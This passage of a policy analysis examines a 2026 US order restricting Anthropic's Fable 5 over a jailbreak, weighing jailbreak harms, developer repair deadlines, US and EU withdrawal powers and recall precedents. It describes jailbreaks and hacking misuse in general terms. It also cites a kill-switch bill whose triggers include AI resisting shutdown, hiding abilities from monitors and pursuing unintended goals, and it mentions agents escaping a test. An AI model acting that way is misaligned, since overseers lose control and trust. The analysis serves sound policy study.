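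The disruption was probably milder than usual because Fable 5 had been out for only three days and Anthropic's other models kept working. The New Stack's *Fable 5 ban* (2026) reported that teams could often switch by pointing their existing tools at another model, though it was unclear whether the replacements could do the hardest work. (The outlet's owner is an investor in Anthropic.) Withdrawing a model that hospitals and banks had relied on for a year would be far more disruptive, so regulators shouldn't treat the disruption in June as typical.

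Defenders lost more because some of them had been using Mythos models for weeks. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that nearly 150 security leaders had signed the letter against the order by 16 June. Experts also feared longer-lasting harm, because a company that expects punishment if its model finds vulnerabilities may remove that ability. Defenders would then lose it even while the model is online. Alex Stamos, who organised the letter, said the order had set a precedent "that American models can't do defensive security research". That overstates the effect, since Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 stayed available for such work, but the incentive he describes is real. Nobody has published a count of the software flaws that went unrepaired during those 18 days.

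Some evidence suggests that users moved to Chinese models, but it is weaker than it first appears. *Quantitative Analysis* (2026), a blog post, tracked traffic on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many companies' models. Anthropic's share fell from 20.7% in the week of the launch to 17.6% in the last full week of June, while the share of GLM models, from the Chinese company Zhipu, rose from zero to 6.7%. The post concludes that GLM took most of the share Anthropic lost.

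But the post's own figures suggest that the launch of a cheap new model probably explains much of the shift, and the order may have made more people willing to try it. MiniMax, which was under no such order, lost 4.3 percentage points over the same two weeks, more than Anthropic's 3.1. Use of the older GLM model also fell over the weekend after the order and jumped only on 16 June, the day Zhipu announced a new version. OpenRouter's customers also aren't typical, because they already switch between models.

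If users move to an open-weight model, where no provider can monitor them, some won't return when the restriction ends, so the reduction in safety can outlast the restriction.

### What an open flaw costs

The damage from leaving a jailbreak open is harder to add up, because victims rarely know which tools an attacker used. Some of that damage also continues after the fix. If an attacker uses a jailbroken model to find 20 unknown software vulnerabilities in a week, he can still use them after the developer blocks the jailbreak, until the software's owners find and fix each one. A developer that takes an extra week to fix a serious jailbreak may therefore expose people for months.

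Safeguards that act late don't help much either. Danny Jenkins, chief executive of the security company ThreatLocker, told Herrera and Nolan that he had used a less powerful Claude model in a demonstration to "completely ransomware a machine". The model identified the result as ransomware only after the machine was locked. This also weakens the case for withdrawing Fable 5 alone, since a model that would do this was still on sale.

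Waiting could do the most harm in biology. Anthropic says its tests show that Fable 5 could give someone developing a biological weapon abilities they couldn't find anywhere else. If so, attackers couldn't get the same help by switching to another model, and the argument that withdrawal achieves nothing fails. Anthropic sells the model, but it has little commercial reason to exaggerate a danger that requires it to block paying scientists.

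### When a developer should act without an order

A developer usually learns of misuse before a government does, because it has the logs. On 30 June Anthropic published commitments on how it will respond to jailbreaks. For the most severe class, it will start deploying preliminary countermeasures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is setting up a team to watch the main channels for jailbreak reports 24 hours a day. It will notify the government of significant jailbreaks and share the new safeguards so that others can test them.

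These commitments are useful but leave Anthropic a lot of discretion. The company decides how severe a jailbreak is, and the post sets no time limit for that decision. It also sets no repair deadline for less severe cases and doesn't specify when the company would take a model offline. Its example of the most severe class is a jailbreak that attackers are already using to devastate power grids or banks. In that case, even the immediate action Anthropic promises would come after people had already been harmed.

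Anthropic has limited access to a deployed model without a formal order. Herrera and Nolan report that it cut off the telecommunications firm that worried officials after they asked it to. A source close to the company told Axios that it did so without a threat of export controls, but the White House says it had made such a threat after learning of the firm's access. Losing one customer costs a company little compared with withdrawing its best model while it prepares to sell shares to the public, so a developer is most tempted to wait in the cases where waiting is most dangerous.

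A developer could reduce that temptation by committing to a deadline in advance. After receiving a credible report with enough detail to reproduce the bypass, it would have 24 hours to establish how much the bypass adds to what attackers can already do. If it couldn't rule out serious new help to attackers by then, it would route the affected kind of request to a weaker model, or limit the model to vetted customers if routing didn't work. It would withdraw the model immediately if attackers were already getting such help and no milder measure could stop them in time. An outside tester would check the severity rating, since the developer has a financial stake in it.

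Repair deadlines need a similar safeguard against overreaction, because a developer can pass a retest by blocking almost everything that resembles the attack. The tester should also measure how many harmless requests the repair blocks, and the developer should publish that number alongside the retest result.

### Two reports on the same morning

Suppose a developer receives two reports about a popular model. All figures are invented. Taking the model offline costs its users $20 million a day in lost work, and an average attack costs its victims $5 million. The developer counts only attacks that wouldn't happen without the jailbreak, so it excludes those that attackers could carry out with another model.

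A researcher has privately reported a phrase that gets the model to find one type of hole in website forms. Scanners already find most of these holes, and the logs contain no use of the phrase by anyone else. The developer expects one extra attack every 100 days, which averages $50,000 of damage a day. A repair will take ten days. Leaving the model online until then would cause about $500,000 in expected damage, while withdrawing it would cost $200 million. Even if the developer has underestimated the danger a hundredfold, withdrawal would cost four times as much as it saves. The right response is to set a repair deadline of perhaps two weeks and watch the logs more closely in case the phrase leaks.

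The other report concerns a universal jailbreak posted on a public forum. Dozens of accounts are using it to hack into hospitals, and the developer estimates that it causes 40 extra attacks a day, at a total cost of $200 million a day. A wider margin and routing won't help, because the jailbreak disguises requests so well that the classifiers don't detect them. Suspending the accounts the developer can identify would only halve the damage, to $100 million a day. The developer should take the model offline within the hour, without waiting for an order.

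The developer can then bring the model back in stages. Vetted customers return the next day, once staff have checked that none of their accounts used the jailbreak. On the third day engineers finish a classifier that stops 95% of the attacks. The two attacks that still get through each day do $10 million of damage, less than the $20 million a day that users lose while the model is offline. So the developer reopens it to the public and keeps working on the remaining 5%.

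If the same jailbreak also produced instructions for a pandemic virus, blocking 95% of attempts wouldn't be enough, because one successful attempt could kill millions. The developer would have to keep the public version offline until it could reliably block biology requests, however much this hurt other users.

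## What the law lets regulators require

Commerce Secretary Lutnick restricted Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export law because no federal statute set out when officials could withdraw a model over a weak safeguard. A European Union statute deals with withdrawal directly, but the European Commission could not enforce it until 2 August 2026, seven weeks after Lutnick's order.

### How an "is informed" letter works

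Export control mostly works through public lists, in which the Commerce Department names the items that need a licence. An "is informed" letter instead imposes the licence requirement on one company, in confidence. The department had used such letters to stop sales of advanced chips to China. According to Rozenshtein, it had never before used export controls to limit access to an AI model.

Lutnick cited two provisions. Under 15 C.F.R. § 744.22, the department can demand a licence for an item if there is an unacceptable risk that military intelligence services in certain countries will get it. Under 50 U.S.C. § 4817(b)(1), part of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it can place "interim controls" on emerging technology that is essential to national security.

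Section 4817's controls apply only to technologies that officials have already identified through a process that includes several departments and public comment. The Harvard Law Review essay mentions no such step for these models. Lutnick could reply that § 744.22 doesn't require it, but then his order would rest entirely on the claim about military intelligence, for which he offered no facts.

A company that receives such a letter can apply for a licence. The reviewing departments have up to 90 days to decide or to pass the case to the president, so Anthropic could have waited far longer than 18 days if Lutnick had not withdrawn the requirement. The Commerce Department can also attach conditions to a licence, which lets it bargain over matters not mentioned in export law, such as how well a classifier works. Anyone who wilfully exports without a required licence faces up to 20 years in prison,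 so few companies would test the legality of a letter by ignoring it.

### Whether using a hosted model is an export

The order was lawful only if Anthropic exports something when it lets a foreigner use Fable 5. Rozenshtein considers three possible exports: the model's weights, its answers, and access to the running model.

The weights are the billions of numbers that make up the model, and they are plainly technology. But they stay on Anthropic's servers when a customer asks a question. An order limited to the weights would have affected some of the company's foreign employees, but no customer would have lost access.

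The export rules could cover some of the answers a model sends to customers. They define technology as "information necessary" to develop or use controlled items, which include some hacking tools. If Fable 5 wrote working attack code for someone in Moscow, that answer might well be an export, but a summary of a novel would not be. Rozenshtein argues that to justify a ban on all use, the government would have to say it couldn't rely on Anthropic's safeguards to stop the dangerous answers. On this theory, the jailbreak matters legally because it is evidence about the safeguards. The Harvard essay objects that Lutnick's letter named the models but didn't identify any particular outputs or any controlled item they would help someone build.

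Access is the hardest to fit into the rules. The rule on deemed exports applies only to a "release" of technology. The department explained in 2016 that briefly seeing an item isn't necessarily a release, and that potential access isn't one either. It has also classified cloud computing as a service outside the rules. A Fable 5 user sends and receives text without seeing the weights or the source code, and the Harvard essay calls it "a considerable stretch" to treat this as a release of the model.

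The government's best reply is that users can copy a model's abilities through distillation, which Anthropic has complained that foreign laboratories such as DeepSeek do to its models. The essay responds by comparing models to ordinary software. Giving a foreigner in the United States a program's source code counts as an export, but giving them the version that a computer runs does not, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code. The comparison helps Anthropic with foreigners in the United States but less with those abroad, because sending that version out of the country can still be an export.

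In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners who use American technology remotely. Rozenshtein takes this as a sign that existing law didn't cover remote use. The bill is weak evidence by itself, since legislators sometimes pass a bill just to remove doubt about what the law already covers, but his reading is consistent with how the department has treated cloud services.

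Rozenshtein called the government's authority "plausible" three days after the order, before the letter was public. The Harvard essay, written with access to the letter, called it "novel and uncertain". The essay makes the stronger case about ordinary customers. The government's theory is strongest for answers that contain attack code, and that would support a much narrower order, such as one requiring Anthropic to block those answers for foreigners.

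The essay also points to an exemption for software that a company has widely disseminated. Anthropic would struggle to use it, because the public can talk to Fable 5 but can't obtain a copy. A developer who publishes a model's weights has a much stronger claim. Export law may therefore apply most strictly to developers who keep control of their models and can repair them, and hardly at all to those who can no longer recall theirs.

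Sanctions law would not have been an easy substitute. American sanctions on Russia already cover some cloud services, but Congress has barred the president from using sanctions law to restrict "informational materials", which may include an AI model's answers.

### Who can overturn an export order

As Under Secretary Kessler explained to the House Foreign Affairs Committee in July, the order went out without an interagency review because the State, Defense and Energy departments have a say only in licence applications, not in the letter that requires a company to apply. S&P Global reports that Gregory Meeks, the committee's senior Democrat, complained that officials were making major policy through private letters to individual companies instead of general rules.

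Courts can do little to review the department's export decisions. A company can sue over an order from most federal agencies under the Administrative Procedure Act, and a judge will strike the order down if the agency had no good reason for it or ignored important evidence. The Export Control Reform Act exempts the department's export decisions from this review (50 U.S.C. § 4821). The export rules let companies appeal many decisions within the department, but those appeals go to the under secretary, who in this case was Kessler.

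A company can still argue that officials broke the Constitution or exceeded the powers Congress gave them, but both arguments are hard to win. In 2022 a federal appeals court in Washington refused to take Changji Esquel, a Chinese clothing manufacturer, off an export blacklist while its case continued. The judges held that the company could not use the Administrative Procedure Act and would have to show that the Commerce Department had plainly exceeded its authority. A company can't meet this standard just by persuading a judge that the department misread the law.

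Anthropic would still have had a reasonable case, because whether access is an export is a question about how far the statute reaches. But it would have had almost no way to argue that the Amazon bypass was trivial or that other models could do the same, because Congress ruled out review of how well officials weighed the evidence.

The only party known to have sued over the order is a customer, Legion LegalTech, a San Jose company that makes drafting software for lawyers. It relied on Anthropic's models and employed Canadian developers who worked from Canada. According to The Next Web's *Legion LegalTech sues US over Anthropic Fable 5 and Mythos 5 shutdown* (2026), it filed its complaint in Washington on 23 June and asked the court to set the order aside. It described the harm to its business as "immediate, irreparable, and existential" and argued, among other things, that Anthropic exports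 nothing when it gives a customer access over the internet. Anthropic did not join the case and thanked the administration for working to resolve the matter.

Legion dropped the suit after the government restored access, before any judge had ruled on the order's legality. Its lawyer Diana Shutzer said in Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026) that the case had been about whether an agency could shut off commercial AI "without warning, without evidence, and without process". That question remains open. An 18-day order is likely to end before a court can rule on it, and Lutnick kept the right to impose another, so the next company to receive such a letter will be as unsure whether it is legal as Anthropic was.

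### What US law says about unequal treatment

An agency that treats two similar companies differently normally has to explain why, and a court can overturn its decision if it doesn't. That rule also comes from the Administrative Procedure Act, so Anthropic couldn't have used it against an export order.

The Constitution gives weaker protection. In *Village of Willowbrook v. Olech* (2000), a village demanded a 33-foot-wide strip of a homeowner's land in return for connecting her to the public water supply, although it had asked her neighbours for only 15 feet. The Supreme Court let her sue even though she belonged to no disadvantaged group. Someone bringing such a claim must show that officials deliberately treated them differently from others in a similar position, and that no rational reason could explain the difference.

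Anthropic would probably lose on both points. It rates the model behind Fable 5 above every rival at hacking, so a judge could easily find that GPT-5.5 was not in a similar position. The same difference is a rational reason to act against Fable 5 alone. Courts also accept that officials can't catch everyone. In a 2008 case, the Supreme Court gave the example of a speeding driver on a busy road, who can't challenge a ticket just because the police officer let other speeders go.

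Retaliation would be a more promising claim. The Constitution forbids officials to use their powers to punish a company for what it says, and Anthropic had publicly refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance. The Defense Secretary's gloating over the order would help its case. But Anthropic would have to show that the government wouldn't have issued the order without that public refusal, and the government could answer with classified evidence about the model. Under American law, a developer therefore has very little chance of restoring access to a model by proving that its rivals share the weakness.

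### The voluntary testing scheme

On 2 June, President Trump signed an executive order that set up voluntary testing. He had planned to sign a broader version on 21 May but changed his mind, reportedly after calls from David Sacks and technology executives (Mitchell, 2026, *Trump Signs Scaled-Back Executive Order on Preventing AI Cyber Threats*).

The signed order gave a group of agencies led by the National Security Agency (NSA) 60 days to create secret tests of how well AI models can hack. Ropes & Gray's *Trump's AI Cybersecurity Order* (2026) explains that the NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models" after consulting other officials. Developers of those models can choose to give the government early access, and officials help them pick "trusted partners" who also get the model before the public. BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive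 Order* (2026) says the government gets up to 30 days with a model before those partners receive it. The May draft had allowed 90 days, and some in the industry wanted 14.

This scheme would have given officials no basis for acting on the Amazon bypass. It applies to models before release, and its tests measure how well a model can hack, so a model's safeguards wouldn't affect whether it reaches the threshold. Because the tests are classified, outsiders also can't check whether officials apply the threshold evenly.

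Kessler made the scheme sound less voluntary when a congressman asked him what would make the next developer come forward. He replied that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models" if they stay out. A developer that declines to take part now risks a letter from the Commerce Department like the one Anthropic received.

### Bills before Congress

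The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill in the US House of Representatives, would give the Department of Homeland Security explicit power to shut down AI models. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced it on 23 July. The bill was still in committee on 26 November, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), though Lieu wanted a vote before the session ended in early January.

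The bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, if the company offering them earned at least $500 million from them in the previous year. Such a company would have to be able to cut off single accounts, all users or the whole system. The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a cutoff after consulting the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence. The action would have to be "proportionate to the nature and immediacy" of what had happened.

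The Secretary could give such an order only after a "covered incident", which means one of these:

- the system sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down;
- the system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and this kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage;
- the system hides an ability, intention or action from those monitoring it;
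- the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls loss of control.

The list does not include jailbreaks. Under the bill's text, the Secretary can act only after an incident has occurred, although in *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch* (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, 2026) the sponsors describe a power over systems that "can cause" catastrophic harm. Incidents during structured testing don't count. Amazon's researchers were testing Fable 5 and harmed nobody, so the Secretary could not have used this power in June.

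The loss-of-control clause, though, is broad enough that people could disagree about what it covers. One of its examples is a system that behaves contrary to its developer's instructions in a "high-stakes context". If a criminal jailbroke a model and used it to attack a hospital, officials could say the model had done this. The developer would answer that the model was pursuing the criminal's goal and had none of its own.

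Under the bill, a company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider an order, but it would have to obey in the meantime. The Secretary would have five days to reply, and silence would count as a refusal. The company could also challenge the order in the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. Defying an order could cost it $20 million a day. The bill offers more protection than Anthropic had, because it specifies a trigger, a deadline and a court. But it doesn't require the Secretary to give the company any evidence before the order takes effect.

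An opinion article in CyberScoop, *The AI Kill Switch Act is repeating the Clipper Chip's mistakes*, compares the bill to a 1993 government plan to give police a built-in way to listen to encrypted phone calls, in which researchers soon found a serious flaw. The comparison is poor for hosted models, because Anthropic could already switch off Fable 5, and did so within hours, so the bill would add no new weak point. The article is more persuasive in its complaint that the exemption for testing keeps the incidents that first alarmed Congress outside the bill. The July break-in at Hugging Face began inside an OpenAI test of an unreleased model. Lawyers could argue about whether it stayed exempt after the agents got out, because the bill defines testing as happening in a controlled environment.

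The FRONTIER Act, introduced the same day, would let the Commerce Secretary act earlier, before anyone is hurt. WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) reports that the Secretary could suspend or restrict a company's AI development over an "imminent catastrophic risk". A bypass that turned up known flaws would hardly qualify. A third bill would have required developers to build a kill switch and left them to decide when to use it. Senator Rand Paul blocked an attempt to fast-track it on 16 September, according to News' *US Senate blocks AI 'kill switch' bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026).

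### State laws

California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a plan for handling catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, including a company's failure to follow its own plan. The law gives no official the power to withdraw a model. It also would not have required Anthropic to report the Amazon bypass, because reportable incidents are events such as deaths, theft of model weights that leads to injury, or a model deceiving its developer.

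New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows the same pattern. The legislature first passed a version that barred developers from deploying a model if it posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but amendments agreed with the governor removed that ban. It would have been the closest thing in state law to a ground for keeping a model with weak safeguards off the market.

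Illinois also has a frontier safety law. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the office of Lori Trahan, who co-wrote the FRONTIER Act, says the bill would move all three states' laws to the federal level. The bill would require developers to publish risk plans, report incidents and submit to outside verification. If it resembles the laws it would replace, the Illinois law also governs how developers prepare and report, and doesn't say when a model must go offline.

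### What the European Commission can order

Under Article 91 of the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can demand documents about general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks. Under Article 92, it can test a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, either because the documents were insufficient or to investigate a "systemic risk", meaning a large-scale danger from the most capable models. A panel of scientists can prompt such an investigation by sending the Commission an alert.

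*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the European Commission's testers ask for much more than an ordinary customer gets, including the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the developer's own employees have. They can also have the developer turn off any logging that would record their tests. When assessing an expert's independence, the Commission must consider shared ownership and any contracts with the developer or its rivals in the previous 12 months. Amazon could report a bypass to the Commission, but as an investor in Anthropic it could hardly serve as the independent expert.

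The power to remove a model is in *Article 93*, also published by the European Commission. "Where necessary and appropriate", the Commission may ask a developer to do any of three things:

- comply with its basic duties, such as keeping technical documentation;
- reduce a risk, if an Article 92 evaluation has raised a "serious and substantiated concern" about it;
- restrict, withdraw or recall the model.

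The Commission needs an evaluation and a serious concern before it can ask for a repair. The clause on withdrawal has no such condition, so on a literal reading the Commission could use the harshest measure without meeting either requirement. EU law partly makes up for this by requiring the Commission's measures to be proportionate. A court would want to know why a repair would not have been enough, and the Commission could hardly explain that without having examined the model.

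Article 93 lets the Commission "request" measures, but a developer who refuses can be fined. *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Before requesting a measure, the Commission may hold a "structured dialogue" with the developer. If the developer offers to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer binding and close the matter. Lutnick's letter of 30 June similarly ended the dispute with Anthropic through promises, though Spencer Fane notes that their specific terms remain undisclosed.

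### The developer's right to be heard

*Article 94* of the European Union's AI Act (2024) gives developers of general-purpose models the same procedural rights makers of toys and machines have under *Regulation (EU) 2019/1020* (2019). An authority must state the exact grounds for a measure and tell the company how to challenge it. Before acting, it must give the company at least 10 working days to respond. If the matter is too urgent for that, the authority can act first, but must then hear the company as soon as possible and review the measure promptly.

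In the July regulation, the Commission also gave itself the power to order interim measures, including keeping a model off the market, if there is an urgent risk of serious damage to health, safety or another public interest that the Act protects. It needs only a *prima facie* finding (one that looks right at first sight) that the developer has broken the Act, but a successful jailbreak doesn't establish that by itself. The Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, and a developer can do that competently and still have its model jailbroken.

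A developer might also challenge this emergency power in court. The Commission based the regulation on two articles that let it settle the details of evaluations and of proceedings that lead to fines. The developer could argue that blocking a model is too important to count as a procedural detail.

The EU's principle of equal treatment also requires the Commission to treat comparable companies alike unless it has an objective reason not to, and a developer can challenge a breach in court. But the EU's courts have long refused to let anyone rely on an unlawful act committed in someone else's favour. If Fable 5's safeguards fell short of the Act, Anthropic couldn't defend itself by showing that OpenAI's did too. The comparison with GPT-5.5 would help Anthropic only if both models complied, or if both fell short and the Commission chose a harsher remedy for Fable 5 without an objective reason.

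### Comparing a model with a safe one

The EU's code of practice, published in July 2025, lets developers make limited arguments based on comparisons with other models. Companies can use the code voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. According to Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026), Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Microsoft and Mistral, among others, have signed it.

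A signatory can skip some work, such as bringing in outside evaluators, if its new model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model on a given risk. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on tests of dangerous abilities, and the signatory must know of no difference that would make the new model riskier. The reference model must count as safe, usually because it has been through the full assessment. The signatory must also know the reference model well, including its design and safeguards.

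Anthropic could not have used this clause to defend Fable 5 by pointing to GPT-5.5, because Anthropic doesn't know how OpenAI built GPT-5.5 and says Fable 5's underlying model is better at hacking. It could more easily compare a future model with one of its own. The clause only reduces how much testing a developer does, so it wouldn't stop the Commission from restricting a model that turned out to be dangerous.

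A developer that passes this comparison provides evidence about safety, which Anthropic could not do in June by comparing Fable 5 with its rivals.

### What the Commission had done by December

The Commission sent its first formal information requests in late August. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates them to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. Mondaq reports that one set of questions covered safety and security, and another, sent to more than 30 companies, covered copyright and training data. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, but Arab 48 reports that Chinese companies were among them.

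On 11 September, after several incidents involving OpenAI's agents, a reporter asked whether the Act let the Commission respond. Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases it could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models". Cornelißen considers the mention of a recall in connection with specific incidents new for the Commission. By then the EU's cybersecurity agency was testing both Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

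As far as is publicly known, the Commission had not gone beyond information requests by early December, either to a formal evaluation under Article 92 or to a measure under Article 93. Its approach to a jailbreak that several models share therefore has to be inferred from the law's text.

### The Fable 5 case under EU law

If the powers had been in force in June and Amazon had taken its report to the Commission, the Commission could have asked Anthropic for its test results and for access to the model with its safeguards on and off. The Commission's experts could then have tested whether the "fix this code" technique released the model's hidden hacking ability. Article 92 requires even a request for access to state its purpose and reasons. Lutnick gave less explanation than that when he ordered the models restricted.

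If the Commission had then proposed a restriction on 12 June, Anthropic would have had until at least 26 June to respond, the day Lutnick let the first American organisations back onto Mythos 5. The ordinary European procedure would have kept Fable 5 online during the two weeks the American order kept it offline. That would have avoided the disruption if the bypass was trivial, but it would have given attackers two weeks to use the hidden ability if the bypass did release it.

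To act at once, the Commission would have needed evidence that Anthropic had broken the Act. Anthropic could have cited thousands of hours of outside testing before the launch and monitoring afterwards. The Commission could have replied that a three-word request got past the safeguards within days. Anthropic would probably have won that argument on the published facts, because the report contained only known or planted flaws.

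Proportionality would also have made a full withdrawal hard to justify if Anthropic had offered to send coding requests to Opus 4.8 until it had built a new classifier. The Commission could have made that offer binding instead. It would have had no obvious ground for restricting Mythos 5 either, since nobody had bypassed that model's safeguards.

European law is poorly suited to the government's other worry. Lutnick wrote about foreign military intelligence, while the AI Act covers risks to people in the EU. The Commission can restrict a model only on the EU market, so a Chinese agency could have kept using it elsewhere. If diversion was the real reason for the June order, export control was the more suitable kind of law, though an order limited to a few named countries and suspect customers would have suited that purpose better.

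### How good a safeguard has to be

None of these laws specifies how many hours a safeguard against hacking must withstand attack, or what share of attempts it must block. Since 2 December 2026, the AI Act has contained a more specific test for a different harm, sexual images of people who have not consented. William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026) explains that a company may not offer a system if such images are a foreseeable and reproducible result of using it and it lacks "reasonable and adequate" measures to prevent them. The measures must reflect the state of the art and correct misuse that people observe or report.

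Under this test, a system is illegal only if the result is reproducible and the safeguards are inadequate, so a single successful jailbreak is not enough. A developer who learns of a reliable jailbreak and leaves it open is probably breaking the law, even if ten other tools make the same pictures. But if most competitors prevent the images with a well-known technique, a developer who hasn't adopted it will find it hard to argue that its safeguards are state of the art.

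Legislators could write a similar rule for hacking, but they would also have to specify how much legitimate work a safeguard may block, because so many requests for security work are innocent.

### What each regulator can demand

| Demand | US federal government now | Under the AI Kill Switch Act, if passed | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notice of serious incidents | No general duty; Anthropic promised to report malicious activity | Within 15 days | Without undue delay |
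| Evidence | Export records by subpoena; test results mostly by agreement | Documents and testimony by subpoena | Documents, with fines for misleading answers |
| A repair plan | As a condition of a licence, or a promise in return for lifting an order | Possibly, as proportionate action after a covered incident | Yes, after an evaluation; it can also make a developer's own offer binding |
| A deadline | Any it chooses; the June order applied at once | Developers must obey "as soon as practicable" | It sets one, and must first hear the developer unless the case is urgent |
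| Access for testers | Voluntary, up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | Audits and inspections to check that a developer obeyed an order | Up to the access the developer's own employees have |
| Withdrawal | Indirectly, by requiring a licence for all foreign users | After a covered incident | Where "necessary and appropriate", in the EU only |

The US government and the European Commission could test rival models before restricting one, but neither has to. The Commission can send the same questions to every developer whose model is on the European market, including Chinese developers, and fine those that mislead it, but American officials have no equivalent power.

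## How other safety regimes handle a defect that competing products share

In 2005, after evidence emerged that a whole group of painkillers might cause heart attacks, American drug regulators compared the rival drugs before deciding which to remove. Car regulators later faced a similar decision over exploding airbags, as did the computer industry over flaws in most modern processors. No regulator in these cases forced one product off the market solely for a weakness that its rivals shared. Three cases are too few to establish a rule, but the reasons behind the decisions are relevant to AI models.

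### Vioxx, Bextra and Celebrex

Vioxx, Bextra and Celebrex were COX-2 drugs, a new type of arthritis painkiller designed to cause less stomach bleeding than older drugs such as ibuprofen. Merck withdrew Vioxx on 30 September 2004, after a long trial found that it roughly doubled the risk of serious heart problems and strokes. Trials of Pfizer's Bextra and Celebrex also found signs of danger, and the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had to decide whether those drugs should be withdrawn too.

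Jenkins and Seligman (2005) set out the agency's reasoning in *Analysis and recommendations for Agency action regarding non-steroidal anti-inflammatory drugs*. The table gives the main evidence they weighed, with risks compared to a placebo.

| Drug | Evidence of heart risk | Evidence against | What else set it apart | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vioxx | About double in one trial of up to three years | No significant difference in two trials of Alzheimer's patients | Less serious stomach bleeding than naproxen, an older painkiller | Merck withdrew it |
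| Celebrex | 2.5 times at a lower dose and 3.4 times at a higher one | 1.1 times in a nearly identical trial | Nothing established | Stayed on sale with a stronger warning |
| Bextra | About double after heart bypass surgery; no long trials | No difference after general surgery | Life-threatening skin reactions, with seven reported deaths | Pfizer suspended sales at the FDA's request |

Jenkins and Seligman concluded that they couldn't rank the three drugs by heart risk. They also couldn't show that the older painkillers were safer, because few long trials had compared those drugs with a placebo. Decades of sales didn't establish their safety either, because heart attacks are so common that doctors wouldn't notice a small increase. The officials therefore assumed that every drug in the class except aspirin carried the risk. They recommended a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on an American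 drug label, for every prescription drug in the class.

The officials then looked beyond the shared heart risk to each drug's own risks and benefits. Bextra also caused skin reactions that doctors couldn't predict, and it had no demonstrated advantage over the more than 20 similar drugs on the market. The officials wrote that the heart risk alone would not have justified withdrawing Bextra, because no data showed that its risk was higher than its rivals'. Another painkiller, Toradol, stayed on the market despite a boxed warning, because doctors could inject it into patients who couldn't take pills.

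Worst Pills, Best Pills News objected that Celebrex had no demonstrated advantage either. That describes the evidence fairly, but under the FDA's approach a drug needed a special benefit only to make up for a special harm. The evidence of Bextra's special harm was fairly thin, though, because it came from voluntary reports, which can't give an exact rate.

Harvard Health's *Lessons to learn from the COX-2 saga* describes a consensus in early 2005 that the evidence of heart risk was strongest for Vioxx and Bextra and weaker for Celebrex. This doesn't contradict the FDA's refusal to rank the drugs, because strong evidence of a risk doesn't mean the risk is large. The FDA's outside advisers voted 31 to 1 that Celebrex's benefits justified keeping it on sale, but only 17 to 13 that Bextra's did. According to Prescrire, the advisers would have recommended withdrawing Bextra and Vioxx if members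 who had previously worked for the companies had not voted.

The advisers also voted narrowly that Vioxx's benefits could justify selling it again. Vioxx was off the market because its maker had withdrawn it before regulators acted, and a different company might have kept selling it with a warning. When one product is withdrawn and another stays on sale, that is therefore poor evidence that a regulator found the first more dangerous.

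If officials had followed the FDA's approach in June 2026, they would have given every developer the same duties, because people can jailbreak every leading model. To restrict Fable 5 alone, they would have needed evidence of an extra danger that no extra benefit outweighed. The hacking ability of its underlying model could have been that danger, if the Amazon bypass gave users access to it. But while Bextra's skin reactions had no benefit, defenders want a model that is good at finding software flaws, so a regulator would have to count the same ability as both a harm and a benefit.

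### The Takata airbags

Takata supplied airbag inflators to many carmakers. The inflators contained a chemical that burns to fill the bag with gas, and years of heat and moisture could degrade it so that the inflator burst in a crash. By 1 December 2016, such ruptures had killed 11 people and injured at least 184 in the United States, according to the *Third Amendment to the Coordinated Remedy Order With Annex A* (2016) from NHTSA, the US car safety regulator. When NHTSA took charge of the recalls in November 2015, they covered about 23 million inflators and 12 manufacturers. A little over a year later, they covered about 61 million inflators and 19 manufacturers.

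No single supplier could make that many replacements in a reasonable time, so NHTSA ranked the cars by risk, using the inflator's age, the humidity where the car had been, and whether the inflator was on the driver's side, the passenger's side or both. Ridella explained in *Coordinated Remedy Program Proceeding* that an inflator in an eight-year-old car that has always been in Miami is more likely to rupture than one in a three-year-old car.

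The December 2016 order divided the cars into 12 groups. Manufacturers needed parts ready for the most dangerous group by March 2016 and for the last group by September 2020. For the groups added in 2016 and later, each manufacturer had to repair 15% of the cars within three months of starting, 60% within a year and all of them within two and a half years.

Some owners first received a new inflator of the same faulty design. NHTSA accepted this as a temporary repair because the propellant takes years to degrade, and it put their cars in the last two groups for a permanent repair. Takata also had to prove by the end of 2019 that a related type of inflator, which contained a drying agent, was safe, or NHTSA could order a recall of those too.

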